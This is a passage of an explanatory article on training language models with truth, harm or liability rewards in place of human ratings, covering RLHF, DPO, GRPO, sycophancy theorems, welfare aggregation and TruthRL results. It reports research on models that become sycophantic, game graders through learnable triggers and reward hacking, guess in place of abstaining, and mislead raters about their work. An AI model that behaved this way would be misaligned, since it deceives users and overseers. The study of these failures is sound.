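# Training language models on truthfulness, harm or liability instead of human preferences

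## Human ratings and the scores proposed to replace them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that generates text, to give answers people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. In 2022, OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still describes RLHF as the standard approach for frontier models.

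Some researchers want to replace human ratings with a different training signal. They would reward an answer for being true, or penalise it for the harm it could do to anyone or the legal liability it would create. They worry that raters can like an answer that is false or that hurts someone outside the conversation, and that training on ratings makes models truthful and safe only to the extent that raters reward truth and safety.

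Suppose a seller asks a chatbot for an advertisement saying that a supplement cures diabetes. Draft A is a well-written version of what the seller ordered, with the claim of a cure in the headline. In draft B, the chatbot tells the seller that no supplement is known to cure diabetes and offers an advertisement that describes the ingredients and advises readers to keep taking their prescribed treatment. Which draft should training reinforce?

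### From ratings to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they sampled between four and nine answers each, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that raise that number.

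The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the reward of answer A. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When the two rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. When A's reward is one point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and when it is three points higher, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. If 73 in 100 raters prefer the supplement advertisement with the cure in the headline, draft A ends up about one point above draft B.

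The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that ratings therefore determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ for every prompt. For example, adding ten points to the score of every possible supplement advertisement leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This does not affect the training step, where the constant also cancels, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to set a limit, because no point on the scale means "unacceptable". *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) similarly observes that preference data record which of two responses is better, though neither need be correct.

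The language model in training goes by the name of the policy, written π, because it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Its training objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy produces. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from the imitation step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

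This objective has an exact solution, a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the two drafts are the only options, the reference model writes draft A 20% of the time, and draft A has the one-point reward lead that a 73% majority of raters gave it. The optimal policy then writes draft A about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 97% with β = 0.2. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become near-uniform behaviour in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training amplifies a bias in the ratings under certain conditions.

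Whether raters would favour draft A depends on their instructions. While collecting training comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, with a partial exception for helpfulness only outside "high stakes" areas such as medical advice. The same raters would therefore be expected to favour draft A under the training instructions and draft B under the evaluation instructions. RLHF does take truth and harm into account, but only with the weight the raters give them, which the training instructions here deliberately kept low.

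A separate complaint concerns whose ratings count. Contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not "human values" at large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model that pools everyone's labels has a built-in aggregation rule that nobody chose. The people who will read the supplement advertisement are not among the labelers.

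### The score and the algorithm

Arguments about replacing RLHF often conflate the choice of what to score with the choice of algorithm to optimise the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm used in most of the experiments on alternative scores, treats the reward function and the algorithm as separate components of any training method, and either can be changed without changing the other.

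InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with that network. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt, scores each, and computes for answer i the advantage

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

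GRPO training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled groups of 64 answers per question. The formula works with rewards from any source, so switching from PPO to GRPO does not by itself move a model away from training on preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lists GRPO among the usual ways to optimise a preference reward, and *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) includes a GRPO run scored by a Bradley-Terry reward model.

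Neither is direct preference optimisation (DPO), although it drops the reward model altogether. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and rearranged it, so that the reward appears as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Inside the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs:

−log σ( β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] ).

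Minimising the DPO loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still has the same objective as RLHF. If sellers' favourite drafts are marked as the chosen answers in the dataset, DPO will produce a model that writes draft A.

AI-written ratings replace the human rater with a model. In Constitutional AI, as summarised in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a judge model (a language model that grades answers) applies written principles. This is cheaper than hiring contractors and may be more consistent, but the training signal is still a judgment that one answer is better than another.

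Cases are harder to classify when the pairs come from some other kind of score. *LexReward* (2026) reports DPO on pairs of legal answers, ordered by a rubric that covers style, legal elements such as facts and statutes, and the quality of the reasoning. The algorithm is standard preference training, but the order comes from a checklist rather than from which answer someone liked more. A workable test is to look at the question the grader answered. A grader who is asked which answer is better gives a preference, while one who is asked which contains fewer false statements gives a truth score, even though it takes the form of a comparison.

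### Truth, harm and liability

A truthfulness reward depends on whether an answer is correct or supported by evidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest such reward, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention ("I don't know") and −1 for a false answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − 1 for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. If abstentions also scored −1, guessing could never do worse than abstaining.

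Suppose a GRPO group contains two answers, one abstaining and one false. If both earn −1, both have zero advantage and the pair provides no training signal. If the abstention earns 0 instead, its advantage is +1 and the false answer's is −1. When the same abstention is paired with a correct answer, its advantage is −1, so the model also learns to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know".

Scoring the truth of longer texts takes more steps. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a system called RLFH that splits a response into single statements, checks each against outside sources and turns the results into rewards. It is unclear what such a system should check in an advertisement. The headline of draft A is false as a statement about diabetes, but the chatbot wrote it on request. A fact-checker that didn't distinguish requested text from the chatbot's own claims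 would also fail a short story in which a bear befriends a seal, which is one of the sample prompts published with InstructGPT. Truth scores apply most clearly to questions, which made up only 15% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, while 45.6% were requests for generated text of this general kind.

A harm-severity reward gives an answer a lower score the more harm it could do. To apply it, someone has to estimate how many people the answer will reach, how likely they are to act on it and how bad the results could be. The case for using this reward rests on a distinction in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) between direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. Those effects include externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who neither wrote the prompt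 nor rated the answer. An example is the harm to a reader with diabetes who stops treatment because of draft A.

A harm-severity reward requires estimating such effects from the text alone, which is hard. OpenAI ran into this problem when Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

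A liability score estimates whether an answer would make someone legally responsible for harm, or how much they would owe. One natural way to calculate it is to multiply the chance that a court finds against a defendant by the damages. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) lists possible grounds for a claim over an AI system's harms, including negligence, failure to warn, misrepresentation and breach of warranty. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes medical expenses, lost wages, and pain and suffering among the losses that compensation can cover. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) made an early proposal of this kind, which was to draw training feedback from court opinions because human raters have cognitive limits and biases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls the broader programme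 "legal alignment".

Here is how each assessor would probably score the two drafts.

| Assessor | Draft A: the cure in the headline | Draft B: a correction and a modest advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater told to put helpfulness first | High. The seller gets what he ordered. | Lower. It is polite and usable, but not what he asked for. |
| Fact-checker | −1, for a false central claim | +1, if the list of ingredients is accurate |
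| Assessor of harm to readers | Severe. Some readers may give up treatment that works. | Slight. Some may waste money on the supplement. |
| Liability assessor | High. An explicit false promise, with possible hospital bills and lost wages. | Low. It makes no such promise and tells readers to continue treatment. |

The last three rows agree, but the replacements can disagree in other cases. If the headline of draft A instead read "Customers with diabetes tell us they have never felt better", and customers really had written in to say so, a fact-checker working statement by statement would now pass it. The assessor of harm would not, since a reader could still take the hint and stop treatment. The liability assessor would have to guess whether a court would treat the hint as a promise, and whether it would hold the seller or the company behind the chatbot responsible. Harm and liability scores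 can also differ because an injury that nobody can trace to the advertisement is as bad as any other but adds nothing to a liability score.

### Mixtures

Many of the proposals do not remove ratings at all. They keep a preference or helpfulness score as one term and add another, in the simplest case as

total reward = preference reward − λ · harm.

The ranking then depends on λ, the weight given to harm. If draft A leads by one point on preference but is three points worse on harm, it still scores higher overall whenever λ is below one third.

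Safe RLHF, which several later systems build on, uses a limit on harm instead of a fixed weight. Annotators compare pairs of answers to train the reward model and, as *ProSocialAlign* (2025) explains, also label single answers as safe or harmful to train a separate cost model. The single-answer labels mark where answers stop being acceptable, which comparisons don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also keeps the reward and cost models separate, and makes the limit deliberately pessimistic during training so that the finished model is more likely to pass a final safety test. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out the theory for related systems that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Truth scores can also be combined with human preferences. Fact-RLHF, another system in the *Sailing by the Stars*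 survey, trains its reward model on human preferences together with image captions and multiple-choice answers.

When training on a mixture of human ratings and a term for truth or harm outperforms plain RLHF, the experiment supports adding that term. It can't show that the ratings were unnecessary, because the training still used them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The most modest claim is that training on a new score improves what the score is meant to measure. For example, a model trained for truthfulness makes fewer false statements than before, or one trained to avoid harm writes fewer dangerous advertisements. A before-and-after comparison can establish this only if it uses a measure other than the training score, because a model can raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure (reward hacking).

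The claim that the improvement comes without a loss of usefulness needs separate evidence. A model that refused to write any advertisement would do very well on harm and liability but be useless to an honest seller. RLHF has had a similar problem, called the "alignment tax". InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss, though not all of it, by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes those losses to one training recipe rather than treating them as inevitable. Any loss under a new score would also depend on the training recipe, so experimenters have to measure usefulness each time, on requests where a refusal counts as a failure.

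The strongest claim is that the new score does both of these things better than RLHF. Testing this requires a second model trained with RLHF from the same starting point, on the same prompts, with the same algorithm and equally careful tuning. A gain over the starting model is not enough, because RLHF also produces such gains. For example, on tasks where the answer should use only information given in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%, even though InstructGPT was trained on comparisons from raters who were instructed to put helpfulness ahead of truth.

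## Mathematical results on what training on ratings rewards

Shapira and colleagues worked out how training on ratings changes the share of sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false. In their example, a user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it can. It can't, but a rater may still prefer the answer that agrees with him. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a different weakness of ratings, which appears when people want different things and training combines their choices into one score.

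### How training amplifies agreement

The argument starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this coefficient, so a larger β in their formulas means stronger optimisation. Here it still means weaker.)

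Now pick any property of an answer, such as agreeing with the false belief, and let g equal 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Their first theorem gives the effect of training on how common the property is:

share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance runs over the answers that the reference model would give. It is positive when answers with the property have, on average, a higher value of exp(r/β) than answers without it. The proof takes only a few lines: put the optimal policy into the average of g, subtract the old average, and what remains is the definition of a covariance. For a yes-or-no property the right-hand side becomes

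p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the answers that correct the user.

Suppose 40% of the reference model's answers tell the user that muscle turns into fat, and that each of these earns 0.5 more reward than any correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% majority of raters is enough to produce that gap. At β = 1 an agreeing answer gets e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of a correction, so the share of agreeing answers rises to

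0.4 × 1.65 / (0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6) ≈ 52%.

At β = 0.25 the factor is e² ≈ 7.4 and the share is about 83%. The raters are equally biased in both cases, so the difference comes only from the strength of optimisation.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify. With the same ratings and β = 0.25, agreement would rise from a starting share of 1% to about 7%.

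Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-N method the change in the share is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is an answer's quantile when the reward model ranks everything the reference model might write. Since only the rank enters the formula, the size of the lead is irrelevant. In the muscle example, the selected answer agrees with the user unless all N samples correct him, which gives 64% agreement for N = 2 and 87% for N = 4. A reward gap of 0.01 would give the same percentages as a gap of 0.5.

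### Which ratings produce the gap

Optimisation can amplify a reward advantage for agreeing answers but can't create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace that advantage back to the ratings. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one to log-odds. Their measure of labeller bias is the average of these log-odds. If the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and there are enough of them, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy then rises exactly when the bias is positive.

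Under this result, sycophancy can fall even when most raters prefer agreement, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09. Very gentle training (β = 20, say) makes agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, however, the fawning answers almost vanish, but the ordinary agreeing ones gain enough to raise agreement from 40% to 47%. A prediction based only on the average reward gap would therefore get the direction wrong at β = 1.

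Real ratings never fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but the result still holds if the bias is large compared with the error of fit. For example, if every relevant probability lies between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, the theorem guarantees that agreement earns more reward only when the bias reaches about 0.33, or roughly a 58% majority.

### How often reward models favour agreement

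Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models have this tilt. They took factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

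On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The rate was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. As predicted, when best-of-N selection used a larger N, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A larger N therefore made the model more truthful on most prompts. In a separate comparison over the full set of prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the checkpoint it started from.

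The 30–40% figure is less reliable than the theorem. The instruction for agreeing answers also barred the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, so the reward models may have rewarded the confident tone rather than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for style. Some prompts also fit the question badly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

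Later work supports both the finding and the worry about tone. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that sycophancy persisted. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", which would encourage guessing. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained such a hedge.

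### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, with

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, training on the corrected reward yields the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by KL divergence. In the muscle example λ comes to 0.5 for any β, which cancels the raters' bias exactly.

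That only returns the model to 40% agreement, because the constraint only requires that training not increase agreement. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so the method needs a truth score in addition to the ratings. Without one, the penalty would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The method also needs a detector for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

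### When people want different things

Even honest, well-informed raters can disagree, because an answer may help some people and hurt others. Wojtowicz and colleagues model this with choices between two options, each described by a list of numerical features. Their key assumption is that utility is linear, meaning that a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and only the weights, θ_n for person n, differ between people.

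For a question z, let α_z be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and let P_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is the average over questions

ψ = E[α_z · (P_z − ½)].

The impact vector ψ records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Person n's welfare is then θ_n · ψ, and average welfare is the dot product of the average θ and ψ. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising welfare over them is a linear optimisation problem, even though welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters.

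They prove that pooled RLHF, which ignores who gave which rating, has the same effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and copying their choice. Their version of RLHF has no KL penalty, and the model reproduces the fitted choice probabilities. The exact solution above gives the same behaviour at β = 1 if the reference model gives the two options equal probability.

Suppose 100 people rate the two drafts of the supplement advertisement. Ninety prefer draft A, which has the cure in the headline, by one unit of utility. The other ten have diabetes and prefer draft B by 20 units. On average draft B is better by 1.1 units, so a model that maximised average welfare would always write B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, 73% of the ninety and almost none of the ten choose A, so the pooled model writes A about 66% of the time.

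| | How often it writes draft A | Average welfare compared with a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Model that maximises average welfare | 0% | +0.55 |
| Pooled RLHF | 66% | −0.17 |

The welfare gap is 0.72, and each of the ten people with diabetes ends up 3.2 units worse off than with a coin flip. Their strong preference has almost no extra effect because someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it 99% of the time, and that rate can't exceed 100%. Stronger optimisation makes the outcome worse. With β = 0.2, the same reward would have the model write A 96% of the time.

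Comparisons lose information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, however the comparisons are combined. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a training method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter t sets how decisively people choose. At t = 5, someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the best 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

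RLHF falls well short of that guarantee, because its worst-case ratio grows exponentially with t once training has to stay close to the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does at least as well as any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons, keeps the ratio near t/2, essentially the best possible. Since Nash learning also uses only preference comparisons, much of RLHF's worst-case loss comes from how it combines them. These results are for the worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller.

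### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor, θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n. The solution has the same form as ordinary welfare maximisation, but gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Replacing θ_n with a group's average preference sets a floor for the group. The floor might be zero, so nobody does worse than with a coin flip, or it might let each person lose at most, say, 5% of the best outcome available to them.

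Setting a floor on each person's welfare can greatly reduce the average. If the advertisement is the only question, a floor of zero for everyone forces the model to choose A and B equally often, because any lean towards A hurts the ten and any lean towards B hurts the ninety. Average welfare drops from 0.55 to zero. If everyone may lose up to 0.1 units, the model writes B 60% of the time and average welfare is 0.11. With many questions, average welfare can fall by less, since a person who loses on one question may gain on another.

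The same framework measures externalities, in a narrower sense than harm to outsiders. The externality of person n on person m is the change in m's welfare when training includes n's data, or θ_m · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ), where ψ₋ₙ is the impact of a model trained without n. In the example, including the ten people changes the welfare-maximising model from always writing A to always writing B. Each of the ninety loses one unit, and each of the ten gains 20.

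Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these quantities from four datasets of human choices. They fitted a preference vector to each participant and worked out the consequences of each rule, without training a language model.

| Dataset | The choice | Average lead of the majority's option | Welfare lost by copying a random participant | Welfare lost by assuming linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Which of two patients gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% | 1.1% |
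| Community Alignment | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 60 points | 26.0% | 4.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Which recipient gets donated food | 52 points | 31.0% | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | Which group a vehicle should spare | 41 points | 41.8% | 1.7% |

The fourth column shows how far average welfare falls short of the optimum. These figures apply to RLHF only if each labeller always picks the option he prefers and everyone has equal weight on every question. The losses are largest where people disagree most. In the theoretical worst case, the rule loses practically all of the achievable welfare, but this requires a small group with intense preferences and a nearly indifferent majority. None of the datasets has this pattern, so their losses are far smaller.

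Community Alignment, with 2,387 annotators, is the dataset most similar to chatbot training. Pooled RLHF and the model that maximised average welfare both left some of its annotators worse off than a coin flip would. Guaranteeing each annotator a minimum level of welfare removed that harm but lowered the average. The reduction came from a small number of annotators whose minimums were binding, and including them substantially lowered welfare for everyone else.

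The last column comes from a test of the linear assumption. Wojtowicz and colleagues added the square of every feature to the utility function, which improved predictions of people's choices on both of their measures only for the kidney data. They then calculated how much welfare a planner would lose by ignoring the squared terms. The losses are small, but the test can't detect anything the features leave out. For Community Alignment, 15 numbers represent all the differences between chatbot answers.

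The remedy still uses preferences but weights them differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even the ordinary RLHF training loss can recover the population's average preference if the developer knows who gave each rating and can reweight people for each question. In the advertisement example, the developer would have to estimate how strongly the ten people with diabetes feel, then give them about two thirds of the weight. If the ten are readers who never rated anything, the data contain only the ninety's choices, the model writes A 73% of the time, and no floor protects the ten because nobody has estimated their utilities.

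### Better ratings or a different score

One response to biased ratings is to fix the data. If raters in the muscle example split evenly, the reward gap would disappear and training would leave the share of agreeing answers at 40%. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. If so, hiring separate raters would help, but the researchers did not test this.

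Repairing the reward model afterwards has had mixed results. For each bias, Fein and colleagues looked for a single corresponding direction in the reward model's internal activations and removed it. This reduced biases about length, answer position and hedging, but worked poorly on sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports more success with a 2025 method that builds the correction into the reward model's training and makes the model less likely to choose flattering but wrong answers.

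More careful ratings also have limits. The usual quality check is whether raters agree with one another, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check misses biases shared by people who work under the same conditions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a theorem about raters who observe only part of what a system did. If the policy that looks best to them is not among the best, then compared with an optimal policy it must make raters overestimate its work or sacrifice performance to show its work off. Someone who rates an answer before its consequences are known is in a similar position.

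These results don't show that a truth or harm score would do better than human ratings, because the covariance theorem holds for any score. Suppose a truth score gives −1 to answers that agree with the user about muscle and +1 to those that correct him. If the score is always correct, agreement falls from 40% to about 8% at β = 1 and to 0.02% at β = 0.25. If a faulty fact-checker instead scores agreeing answers 0.5 higher than corrections, agreement rises to 52% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.25, the same as with biased raters. A harm score that treated blunt corrections as hurtful could have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues call such a case a specification failure, and think their results support feedback from explicit rules or models. The mathematics supports using such feedback only if it favours false answers less than the raters did.

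An imperfect truth score can still meet that condition. If the fact-checker wrongly accepts 10% of the agreeing answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the corrections, agreement still falls to about 7% at β = 0.25. Under the theorem, agreement rises only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for GRPO.

These calculations assume that the errors are fixed and that training reaches its exact optimum. At that optimum, wrongly accepted answers stay in their original proportion to rightly accepted ones, but in actual training a model can learn to produce more of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger sometimes destroy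 it. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, researchers made the grader accept wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The trained model then got 0.6% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate grader.

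## Training experiments that score short answers for truth

Truthfulness rewards are easiest to test on short factual questions, because a grader can check each answer against a reference answer. Even so, in the main experiment of this kind, models rewarded only for correct answers usually made more false statements than models trained with RLHF. Models that could also say "I don't know" without a penalty made far fewer.

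### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the model has to memorise each one, and it has little chance of doing so when a person's birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

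Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests discourage abstention. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may score an abstention lower than a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

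The same arithmetic applies when the grade is a training reward. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a. As before, a model with probability p of being right expects 2p − 1 from answering, so it gains by answering only when

2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2.

The developer decides how sure the model has to be by choosing a. The threshold is 0% for a = −1, 50% for a = 0 and 75% for a = 0.5.

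Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for benchmarks, which fixes the abstention score at zero and varies the penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold, so answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 9 points at a 90% threshold and 3 at 75%. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, but its formula gives 3.) They would state the threshold in the question, so that the same model could answer a quiz question at a lower confidence than it would need for a question about a dosage. Ideally, they say, the penalty would reflect the real harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

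This is an argument against all right-or-wrong grading, whether by people or software. It isn't specific to RLHF, since a rater who checks the facts can prefer "I don't know" to a false answer. But the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that included a hedge, so preference training may encourage guessing too.

### What one group of answers teaches

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. For example, a group of eight answers to one question might contain two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The three-way reward gives these +1, 0 and −1 respectively, so its mean is −0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.83. A two-way reward gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to all others, so its mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87.

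| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage under the three-way reward | Advantage under the two-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The two-way reward discourages abstentions as strongly as falsehoods. Under the three-way reward, abstentions become slightly more likely here, because an abstention earns 0 and the group average is below 0. The average is negative whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If the group had four correct answers and two wrong ones, the average would be +0.25 and the abstentions would have a negative advantage. The 50% threshold therefore results from the sampled answers, and the model's confidence doesn't have to be measured.

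The group in the example contains two correct answers but doesn't discourage abstention. Wei and colleagues, who used this three-way reward in TruthRL, say that one correct answer is enough to discourage it, which is too simple. During their training, though, abstentions did become rarer in groups with a correct answer and more common in groups without one. With the two-way reward, abstentions quickly fell to almost none.

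### TruthRL and its rivals

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two fairly small open-weight models, on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with web pages. They tested the models on other CRAG questions and on NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which were not used in training. The last two require a model to combine several facts. Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with documents retrieved by a search. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

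The experiments compared TruthRL with seven alternatives. The first was the untrained model with a prompt telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure. The trained models received the same instruction. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the reference answers. R-Tuning did the same but replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" for questions the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trained the model on its own reasoning, using samples that ended in the right answer or, for questions it always failed, in an abstention. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement-learning method for teaching models to refuse questions they can't answer. The last two were RLHF and a version of TruthRL with the two-way reward.

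The table gives the percentage of right answers and then the percentage of wrong ones, averaged over the four test sets. The rest are abstentions.

| Method | Qwen, from memory | Llama, from memory | Qwen, with retrieval | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 22.7 / 61.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 / 78.7 | 24.8 / 75.2 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 41.1 / 58.9 |
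| RFT | 23.8 / 48.4 | 31.7 / 56.8 | 41.1 / 30.2 | 37.7 / 53.5 |
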